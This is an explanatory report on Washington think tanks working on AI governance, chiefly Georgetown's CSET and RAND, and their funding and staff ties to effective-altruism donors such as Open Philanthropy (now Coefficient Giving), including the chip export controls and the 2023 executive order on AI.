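# Washington think tanks working on AI governance and their links to effective altruism

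## The institutes, the funders and the kinds of link between them

Washington think tanks are nonprofit research organisations that study public policy and try to get their conclusions to policymakers. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a growing number of them have worked on AI governance, the laws, standards and public bodies that determine how companies build and sell AI systems. Several of the most active take money from, or exchange staff with, organisations that grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

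People disagree about whether this is a problem. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows with such backing might be shaping policy to benefit their funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, sees paying for AI safeguards as a natural job for philanthropy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government moves more slowly and that one would not necessarily want companies to regulate themselves.

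### What a think tank does

Outsiders see an institute's published reports, but its researchers also brief congressional aides, who cover many subjects and have little time for each. They testify at hearings and comment on draft regulations. Some go into government themselves, and an institute can have considerable influence through its former staff even if nobody remembers its reports. Some researchers take political appointments when an administration they favour comes in, and return to an institute when it leaves. Others go on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow an employee of a university or nonprofit for a limited time (an "IPA assignment"). The home institution typically keeps paying the salary, as the Washington Examiner explains.

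An advocacy group starts from a position and campaigns for it with polls, advertising and lobbying. US tax law encourages some separation between advocacy groups and think tanks. Think tanks are usually nonprofits under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits how much they may lobby, while nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) are free of that limit. A fellowship programme selects people, pays them and places them in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank, as the Horizon fellowships do for AI and other technologies.

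In practice the categories overlap. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, included the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute among the new arrivals, and reported that it had already met two dozen lawmakers and planned to start formal lobbying. She also described the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had just registered its first federal lobbyist. The word "institute" or "center" in an organisation's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it does research, advocacy or lobbying.

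The table sorts the organisations by what they do and by their relation to EA-linked money. Matsakis is the source for the funders dated 2023, and the Washington Examiner for those of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The entries dated 2026 come from *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, an online publication whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving. A year beside a funder means that it funded the organisation at that time, though this may have changed since.

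| Group | Organisation | Type | AI work | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | RAND | Research institute working largely for government | AI security and policy | US government; Open Philanthropy for AI work |
| Established | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Defence and foreign policy think tank | AI and national security | Open Philanthropy among others (2023) |
| Specialist | CSET | Institute within Georgetown University | AI, computer chips and security | Open Philanthropy, for almost everything (2019–2021) |
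| Specialist | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Think tank | Risks from the most advanced AI systems | Rethink Priorities, with Open Philanthropy money (2023) |
| Specialist | Institute for Progress | Think tank | AI within a wider programme on innovation | Open Philanthropy among others |
| Specialist | GovAI | Research institute founded at Oxford | AI governance research and fellowships | Open Philanthropy among others |
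| Advocacy | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Advocacy group | Federal AI legislation | Its co-founder Eric Gastfriend (2023) |
| Advocacy | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) | Polling and advocacy group | Catastrophic risk from AI | Anonymous donors in technology and finance (2023) |
| Advocacy | Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Research and advocacy group | Catastrophic risk from AI | Open Philanthropy among others (2023) |
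| Outside | Abundance Institute | Industry-friendly policy group | Lighter regulation | None named in the reporting (2026) |
| Outside | PauseAI US | Campaign group | A halt to advanced AI development | Not Coefficient Giving, by its director's account (2026) |

The last two organisations, the Abundance Institute and PauseAI US, would agree on almost nothing. The Abundance Institute wants less regulation. PauseAI US shares the fear of catastrophe that moves many effective altruists, but it gets no Coefficient money. Its director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused the funder of turning it down to serve the interests of the AI company Anthropic. The Institute for Progress fits its group least well, because it works on science funding and immigration as well as AI.

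### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism began among philosophers at Oxford. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The movement got its name two years later. It is distinctive in choosing a problem before choosing a charity, and in counting a stranger on another continent as much as a neighbour. Much of the money buys malaria nets and medicines. The movement lost a large donor and much of its reputation in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. By September 2026 it had also become a political target. The Department of War had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective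 altruism" as part of the Trump administration's case against AI regulation.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes how effective altruists came to focus on pandemics, nuclear war and AI by reasoning that, if people not yet born also count, a disaster that cut off or spoiled the future would be worse than almost anything else. Berger described the AI bet to Smith as a low probability of a very big outcome. AI also had almost no donors in 2015, which by the movement's reckoning made each dollar go further. The case for funding work in Washington rests on incentives. When Coefficient Giving (2025) changed its name, it argued that companies collect the rewards of more capable AI at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on others. Economists would usually assign such a problem to a regulator, and a donor who accepts the argument has a reason to pay the people who draft the rules.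 The same reasoning sent many adherents to work inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is how people from one movement came to work both at AI companies and on the rules to govern them.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter whom he later married, set up a foundation called Good Ventures to give away his fortune. Instead of hiring staff, they turned to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the joint project grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures still has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, its largest client, are therefore separate bodies, with Tuna near the top of both.

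Outsiders long treated the two as one. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* calls that "a fair assumption given where we started", and cites the organisation's growing work with other philanthropists as a reason for the new name. Under that name, which it adopted on 18 November 2025, its programme areas became funds that other donors can pay into, and it invites enquiries from anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year.

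Staff at Coefficient Giving first compare whole causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how much philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money would help). Within a chosen cause, programme officers look for recipients, mostly through their own research, though they also publish calls for proposals. In global health they can estimate the benefit per dollar, but nobody can do this with much confidence for a policy institute. Where the ultimate goal is hard to measure, Coefficient relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and a ranking of the candidates against each other, which leaves a great deal to the programme officer's judgement. Coefficient recommends the grants it approves to a donor, who pays for them. The donor is usually Good Ventures, but sometimes another philanthropist or a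 pooled fund. The same grant can therefore appear under Coefficient's name in one document and under the donor's in another.

The terms of a grant matter as much as its size. A recipient may spend general support on anything within its mission. A project grant pays for named work, which gives the funder more say over the subject without affecting the institute's other programmes. An institute that relies on general support from one source is free to direct its work from month to month, but it has a serious problem if that funding ends.

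### How much money

The most reliable figures for Coefficient Giving cover all its causes together, including malaria, farm animals, housing and scientific research. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, and that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures. In September 2026, Smith said it was on course to give away $2 billion that year and had given $7 billion since it began.

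The letter's only figure for AI is for technical safety research, which received $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. This money pays people who study AI systems, few of whom work at think tanks. For AI safety more broadly, including policy, only estimates are available. One, compiled by someone inside the movement from Coefficient's publicly listed grants, is about $400 million for 2025. It leaves out unlisted grants, whose total is unknown. Subtracting the technical research would leave roughly $240 million for all other AI work, from policy institutes and fellowships to journalism and training courses, but the two figures were counted differently, so the remainder indicates only the scale. These totals don't show how much of the money reaches Washington, which has to be established case by case.

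The same estimate puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2026 at $1 billion, the least certain of these figures. Berger warned in the March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. But total giving had more than doubled by September, so a large rise in AI giving is plausible. The upward trend is clear enough either way. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk up to October 2023 at a little more than $330 million. If the estimate for 2025 is roughly right, the organisation now spends more than that in a year.

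The other funders are much smaller. Estimates for 2025 put Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, at about $60 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, at $35 million; Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, at $30 million; and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences at around $10 million each. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has no particular tie to EA. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund make small grants, often to individuals. Transformer also names two other advisers to large donors, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large holding in OpenAI, gave nothing in this field in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026.

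On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the listed funders' money in 2025. The true share could be somewhat different, since funders also give to one another and some money is counted twice. Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other donors to come in and correct its blind spots. If it turns down an institute that works on catastrophic risk from AI, that funding is hard to replace elsewhere.

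### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz, the source of most of this money, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the companies that AI policy would regulate. Anthropic raised its first $124 million in early 2021, and the Washington Examiner names Moskovitz as a major investor in that round. He also served as a board observer, which allowed him to attend board meetings but not vote.

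Moskovitz and Tuna gave the stake away in early 2025. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz moved it to "his charity" to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, when it had reportedly grown to roughly $500 million. On 19 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market flotation, the New York Times described the recipient only as a nonprofit, which the couple's spokesman declined to name. The holding would have been worth billions by then, according to the article, whose opening is reproduced in Matrice Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. It is therefore not publicly known whether Good Ventures owns the shares.

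A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could improperly affect someone's duty, even if there is no misconduct. Because Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, they will not profit personally from a sale. But the nonprofit has more to give away when the share price rises, and if it also supports institutes that write about rules for Anthropic, it takes on some of the conflict. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should all slow down. Those statements do not fit the simplest suspicion, that he funds policy work to help his investment.

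Like Moskovitz, FTX backed efforts to reduce catastrophic risk from AI and held a stake in Anthropic. It invested $500 million, and after it collapsed the stake was sold for $884 million to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025).

### Four kinds of link

A link here means a documented tie through money, staff who moved, a seat on a board or trust, or a shared programme.

Funding is the easiest kind of link to document, but it can pass through intermediaries. IAPS got its 2023 funding from Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked research organisation that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance. Someone who checked only IAPS's direct funder would not have seen that the money came from Open Philanthropy.

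Staff who change jobs bring their contacts and habits of thought with them. A move shows that both organisations value the same skills, but not that the old employer still gives instructions. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House and now runs RAND. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and later went to work for Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

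A seat at another organisation gives a person a formal say in its decisions, or at least a view of them. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, according to Fortune, so the grant and the seat went together. Moskovitz had a weaker tie of the same kind as an observer at Anthropic.

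Shared programmes are the hardest kind of link to establish from outside, unless the partners announce them. Fellowships that place people in think tanks are clear examples of shared programmes. Matsakis reported that IAPS had also been coordinating with CNAS, but she relied on one unnamed person, and neither institute replied to her questions. Her report is a lead that shouldn't carry much weight without firmer evidence.

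Sharing an opinion does not count as a link, because the supposed network would then include many people who have never thought about effective altruism. Many people in Washington, including many defence analysts, want tighter controls on chip exports to China because they worry about the Chinese military.

Taking EA money does not make someone an effective altruist. CNAS, for example, is a national security institute with defence concerns of its own. Berger told Smith that even at Coefficient Giving many of the staff come from outside the movement, such as a vaccine developer who simply wants better vaccines. People can also have ties to EA without a grant on record. Eric Gastfriend of ARI co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, and told Matsakis in 2023 that he was paying for ARI entirely himself. Daniel Colson, who launched AIPI, once helped direct a project to start EA groups at every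 college. He has since tried to distance himself from the movement, and he raised his first money from anonymous donors. Neither man's organisation would have appeared on a list of Open Philanthropy grants at that point, though both men had closer personal ties to EA than most people at CNAS are likely to have.

A grant also doesn't prove influence, because donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledges in an article otherwise critical of these ties. A researcher who argued for export controls both before and after receiving a grant has not changed position for money, although the grant may have helped the argument reach a much wider audience. Distinguishing a grant that changed a researcher's position from one that supported an existing view requires dates and, above all, a record of what the researcher argued before the first payment.

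## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET, a think tank on security and emerging technology that would start with AI. Because this grant created CSET, researchers cannot compare its positions before and after the funding. They can still examine whom the funder picked and why, and whether those people went on to argue what the funder would have liked.

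### The founding grant

*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's public write-up of the grant, explains the reasoning behind it. The funder expected governments to face growing pressure to act on AI and thought good advice would then matter a great deal. It also thought national security officials were too preoccupied with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS, had made the same argument, and Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about it.

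In its public write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy listed the risk that CSET might draw so much attention to AI and security that the government would regulate too early and do harm. This concern does not fit well with the later charge that the money was meant to buy regulation, although Open Philanthropy had reason to appear careful in a public document.

Much of the case rested on Jason Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. His colleagues had more conventional backgrounds. William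 Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had published a book on cybersecurity in 2017. Of the seven other people profiled in the write-up, only Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy.

The funder warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in early 2021, and the funder gave CSET another $42 million that August.

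### Reconciling the totals

The Washington Examiner put Open Philanthropy's support for CSET at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The grant records add up to somewhat more.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of CSET | Five years |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | None given |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support | Three years |
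| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Study of biological research open to misuse | Three years |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists both awards of August 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* covers the $8 million from January. Without that $8 million the total is $97.25 million, so the newspaper, or whoever supplied its figure, probably missed that grant. CSET announced in 2021 that its funding had passed $100 million. Open Philanthropy also made two grants to Georgetown, in 2021 and 2022, for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy. They total less than half a million dollars and are not in the table because Open Philanthropy recorded them under the university, not CSET.

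The dates of the grants matter more than the missing $8 million. Open Philanthropy had awarded all the money by August 2021, but CSET was to spend it over the years to 2025, at an average of roughly $15 million a year. Open Philanthropy had committed $63 million when Matheny left for the White House, and it committed the rest afterwards.

### Who runs and funds CSET now

Murdick succeeded Matheny as director. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, replaced Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's announcement, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Her CSET staff profile, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director. She leads a staff of about 50.

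CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names everyone who made a sizeable gift that year. The funder is no longer listed, either as Open Philanthropy or as Coefficient Giving. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, were the two largest donors, giving $1 million or more each. Eric Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller sums, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

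CSET does not publish the amounts needed to tell how far this counts as diversification. The lower limits of the 2025 bands add up to about $2.4 million, which would not pay 50 people for long, but the top band has no upper limit. CSET may also have been relying partly on the last of the 2021 money, so a donor who gave nothing in 2025 could still have been paying salaries that year.

Over the longer term, Open Philanthropy appears to have supplied most of CSET's money. CSET's report for 2023 listed it as the only donor in a band of $100 million and above, with the next donors at $1 million to $6 million. The *2024 Annual Report* relabelled the top band "$10,000,000+", and CSET's *Funding Policy* still used that label in September 2026. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor in that band, but the list no longer shows that it gave at least $100 million. The list appears to cover CSET's whole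 life. If it does, Open Philanthropy supplied about three-fifths of the money if every other donor gave the maximum for its band, and more than nine-tenths if every other donor gave the minimum.

The newer donors have their own commercial interests in what CSET studies. Nvidia sells the chips whose export CSET's analysts study, and Google builds AI models. CSET requires its staff to declare outside interests to their managers, who can add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. The managers keep these declarations in an internal register that is not public.

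### How an IPA assignment works

CSET's staff have often moved into government, some on assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explains the procedure in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

An agency first chooses the person it wants from outside. That person must work for a university, a state, local or tribal government, a federally funded research centre, or another organisation that an agency has certified as eligible. Once one agency has certified an organisation, all the others can rely on that certification. The person must also have held a career position at the home institution for at least 90 days. Students with research or teaching assistantships do not qualify.

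The agency head, or a delegate, must then find that the posting benefits both sides, and the parties sign a written agreement covering the duties, length and pay. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Some people take a temporary federal appointment. Others go on "detail", doing the agency's work while remaining employees of the home institution. Either way, they can lead projects but cannot formally appraise or discipline federal staff. The agreement should guarantee them their old job or an equivalent one when they return, and if they lose the job at home, the assignment ends immediately.

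The agency and the university negotiate who pays. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that whoever benefits more should pay the larger share. If the agency reimburses in full, the person stays on the university's payroll but taxpayers cover the cost. If it reimburses nothing, the university pays for the government's work, possibly with a donor's money, so the reimbursement terms are the first thing to check for anyone worried about private money in public office.

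People on detail are subject to much the same ethics law as ordinary officials. The statute, in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, counts them as agency employees for the purposes of a list of criminal provisions:

- Section 208 bars them from taking part in a matter in which they, their close family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest.
- Sections 203 and 205 bar them from acting for others in dealings with the government. Guidance from the NIH, the government's medical research agency, makes clear that "others" includes the home institution.
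- Section 209 bars outside pay for government work. Since the Act itself lets a university go on paying the salary, this ban presumably bites on anything paid on top.
- Section 207 restricts what they can do for later employers in dealings with the government.

Section 208, as OPM summarises it, covers the financial interests of the home institution but does not mention the institution's donors or the companies those donors hold shares in. A researcher from an institute with one dominant donor could follow all these rules while working on a policy that affected the donor's investments.

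Outsiders would also have trouble finding out. Agencies used to send their assignment agreements to OPM, which also certified the eligible organisations. Regulations that took effect in May 1997 ended both practices. Agencies must still keep accurate records, and OPM can review them, but no central office routinely receives the agreements. OPM's list of participating organisations is based on agency reports for the 2010 fiscal year.

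### Ben Buchanan and the chip export controls

Ben Buchanan was directing CSET's CyberAI project, on AI and cybersecurity, when Matheny, by then in the White House, brought him in on an IPA assignment to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The Washington Examiner had to file a freedom of information request to learn how he was paid.

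Buchanan became director for technology and national security on the National Security Council and later the White House special adviser on AI, according to the introduction to CSIS's public interview with him, *International AI Policy* (2024). He served in the White House for all four Biden years, according to his biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute. Matheny left much earlier, in June 2022.

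His best-known work there was on the administration's restrictions, announced on 7 October 2022, on exporting to China the advanced chips used to train AI systems. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the policy. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, the write-up of a later interview, credits a small White House team with recognizing early how much AI progress depended on computing power.

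The allegation rests on Moskovitz's links to the chip export controls. Moskovitz funded CSET through Open Philanthropy, and people from CSET joined the White House and restricted chip exports. He had also invested in Anthropic, which in 2025 urged the incoming Trump administration to keep the controls. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and took direction only from the president and his most senior aides. He said he had worked throughout his career for American leadership over China in AI, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts.

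The released documents, as the Examiner describes them, establish the hiring, the task and the payments. The article does not report any instructions to Buchanan from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz or Anthropic. The reimbursement weakens the allegation because it meant that taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay. Without reimbursement, Open Philanthropy's grants could in effect have been paying a White House official.

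The dates also do little to support the allegation. CSET published its paper on the importance of AI chips in 2020, about a year before the pandemic chip shortage became front-page news and before Anthropic had raised its first round of investment. CSET was therefore interested in chips before Moskovitz had any Anthropic shares. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the controls, and a company may well support an existing policy that suits it without having helped create it. Moskovitz did hold his stake while Buchanan was working on the controls, so he had an interest in the outcome, but it was diffuse. Controls that hold back Chinese developers help all the American AI companies, including Anthropic's larger rivals, and anyone trying to favour Anthropic in particular could have found a more direct way. The Examiner does not claim that Buchanan himself owned shares.

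A more serious worry than the one about Anthropic is that Buchanan had a reason to stay on good terms with Open Philanthropy, even if nobody ever mentioned it. An academic on an IPA assignment expects to return to his home institute, and Buchanan's depended on a single donor, Open Philanthropy, which renewed its support in August 2021. It is hard to judge how strong this reason was. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3 million in March 2022 to the CyberAI project he had led, so Open Philanthropy was not the project's only possible source of money. He also eventually went to Johns Hopkins University instead of returning to Georgetown.

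He also became an adviser to Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. This is the most direct tie between Buchanan and the company, and critics could fairly give it more weight than Moskovitz's shares. But he took the role after leaving government. It would be relevant to the controls only if he had expected or discussed such a role while working on them, and nothing in the reporting suggests that he did.

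Buchanan's statement that he followed the rules is therefore believable, but the rules do not cover a donor's investments. The case does show a form of influence that Open Philanthropy had announced in advance. Its 2019 write-up included the goal of preparing CSET's staff and students for key roles in the policy community. By late 2021, as CSET reported with some pride, former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress. If Open Philanthropy had chosen well at the start, it did not need to instruct any of them.

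### What CSET publishes, and whether it follows the funder

CSET puts unusual effort into data. It maintains nearly 60 datasets and translates important foreign-language documents on AI into English, according to CSET's *Who We Are*. It also runs public tools, including a map of scientific research and a guide to the semiconductor supply chain. For a 2025 study, its analysts went through nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military and found that many of the winners were newer vendors from outside the traditional state-owned defence industry. The Wall Street Journal ran the findings as an exclusive, and the chairman of the House China committee spoke at CSET's conference on the subject.

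Work of this kind is fairly easy to check, since another Chinese speaker can compare a translation with the original and another analyst can recount the contracts. If a donor influences such work, it is more likely to be through the choice of subject, and CSET's subjects do overlap with its founder's interests. CSET has published a series of introductions to AI safety, and it makes grants for technical research. In 2025 it held a workshop on using AI to automate AI research, and its priorities for 2026 include the governance of the most advanced systems. But it also publishes on cybersecurity training, vaccine manufacturing and military space policy, which have little to do with why Open Philanthropy wanted an AI think tank.

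CSET says it does not advocate policies as an institution, though its researchers may say which measures they think would help. In 2025, three of them argued in The Hill that a federal moratorium on state AI regulation would damage innovation and national security. Coefficient Giving, which wants more safeguards on AI, presumably welcomed this argument.

Other work fits the funder's views less well. CSET's *Outpaced*, a report from August 2026, recommends ways to get American technology to the armed forces faster and more securely. This contrasts with the 2019 concern that officials thought too much about technological superiority, although Open Philanthropy's name had by then been missing from a year's gifts. An earlier example is better evidence because it dates from when the funder paid for nearly everything. CSET's researchers argued that growth in the computing power used to train AI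 was slowing, and they concluded from a survey of more than 400 AI researchers that talent was the main constraint. Those findings fit poorly with the case for chip controls, the policy for which people most often credit CSET, because that case assumes that computing power is decisive.

That credit may be somewhat exaggerated. In its report for 2023, CSET said it had helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip production, and had informed several administrations about controls on the machines that make chips. It made a more modest claim about the chips themselves, saying that after the administration acted in October 2022, its researchers studied whether Chinese companies could rent the same chips through cloud services. Institutes write annual reports partly to impress donors, so the larger claims need some discounting and are harder to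 believe than the modest one. If CSET shaped the chip rule of October 2022, it probably did so mainly through Buchanan, and no donor is known to have changed his views on China and AI.

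## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

RAND is much older and larger than CSET. It has worked for the US government for about 75 years and runs four federally funded research centres on national and homeland security. Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, became RAND's president in 2022 after leaving the White House, and within a year Open Philanthropy was funding AI work at RAND. In the autumn of 2023, RAND researchers helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI. RAND and its critics disagree about how much they helped. Outsiders can check part of the dispute because, six weeks before Biden signed the order, a RAND researcher told the Senate which policies he wanted.

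### The gifts

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy made the grant because it was impressed by Matheny's record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and thought RAND could use the money well. Matheny started a technology policy training programme and a research fund to produce information for policymakers. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND six more awards.

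| Award date | Amount | Who decides on its use | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Matheny | Training programme and research fund |
| October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Matheny | The same two, the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Matheny | Training programme and research fund |
| July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Not given | "Emerging Technology Initiatives" |
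| August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Matheny | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Matheny | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10,000,000 over three years | Fixed by the grant | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities |
| **Total** | **$42,000,000** | | |

The October 2023 figure is from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and the July 2024 figure is from its list of grants. The sources for the April and August 2024 gifts are Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024) and *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024). The source for the May 2025 gift is Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). The Canary grant appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*,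 which copies the funder's description.

A discretionary gift gives the recipient nearly as much freedom as general support, but one named person decides how to spend it. Open Philanthropy gave up its say over individual projects and relied on Matheny's judgement, which it knew well from CSET. His choices proved predictable, with four of the gifts going partly to the training programme and the research fund.

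This kind of money is probably worth more to the head of RAND than its size suggests. An institute that depends on government contracts mostly studies what its clients request, so its president has little money for subjects no client has requested yet. With the gifts, Matheny could start work on catastrophic risk from AI without first finding an agency to pay for it. But they came in six small instalments over 25 months, whereas CSET had begun with a single five-year grant. A president who hopes for another gift within the year has a reason to keep the donor content, even if the donor attaches no conditions.

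Open Philanthropy also explained its grants much less than it once had. In 2014 it gave RAND $103,000 to study marijuana legalisation in Vermont. *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* discusses the state's budget for the study, the price RAND quoted, the chance that Vermont would never legalise the drug, and the worry that RAND's rates were "fairly high". Open Philanthropy wrote only a few lines about its $10.5 million gift in 2023, mostly listing what Matheny had done with the money.

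Tax filings suggest the table is incomplete. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of those filings, puts Good Ventures' payments to RAND at $39.3 million for 2023 and 2024 combined, while the AI awards in the table for those years total $29.5 million. One payment of $10 million in 2023 matches none of the awards. Two payments of $666,667 look like thirds of a $2 million grant. The filings show no single payment of $6 million in 2024, so RAND may be receiving the August award in parts. The unexplained money could be for other causes, as in Vermont, or for AI work the funder did not list.

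RAND's revenue is about $400 million a year, most of it from government. On that basis, Good Ventures supplied about 7% of it in 2023 and 3% in 2024. But Good Ventures gave nearly four-fifths of the $50 million in private grants to RAND that Grantable counts for 2020 to 2024. RAND could survive losing this donor, which CSET could not have done in its early years. RAND's AI programme would be in more trouble, although it has other donors. Founders Pledge, a charity with EA ties that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave RAND $1 million in 2024, and the High Tide Foundation gave $333,334 for Canary a year before Open Philanthropy funded it.

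### RAND's part in drafting the order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. A few days earlier, Matheny had told RAND's staff that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico reported the remark that December, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. By Cruz's account, Politico also found that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

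RAND gave a slightly different account in September 2025. A spokesperson told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

These versions conflict less than they seem to. Matheny may well have spoken for the institute in 2023 while leaving the work to his staff. A written recommendation that sets a threshold and specifies who should report what is also very close to a draft, and a spokesperson would naturally call it a recommendation while a critic would call it a draft. It is unclear how much of RAND's wording survived review by White House lawyers and the agencies. Only the drafts could show that, and they are not public.

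The White House had good reason to turn to RAND for help, apart from anyone's money, because its officials had former colleagues there. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had previously worked on technology at both the White House science office and the National Security Council. He had also managed research programmes at IARPA, the intelligence research agency Matheny once ran. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought in from CSET, was still at the White House.

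Matheny had recommended this route to others at an effective altruism conference in 2017. He said that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists and that even fairly junior posts could carry great influence, and he mentioned contractors and think tanks as ways to influence government from outside. Fox News paired the speech with an unnamed former defence official, who accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that he wanted a wide range of views and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it saw AI. The speech is on the record and shows that Matheny thought about influence in these terms. The official's claim about his motive is much weaker evidence, since readers can't tell who made it or what that person saw.

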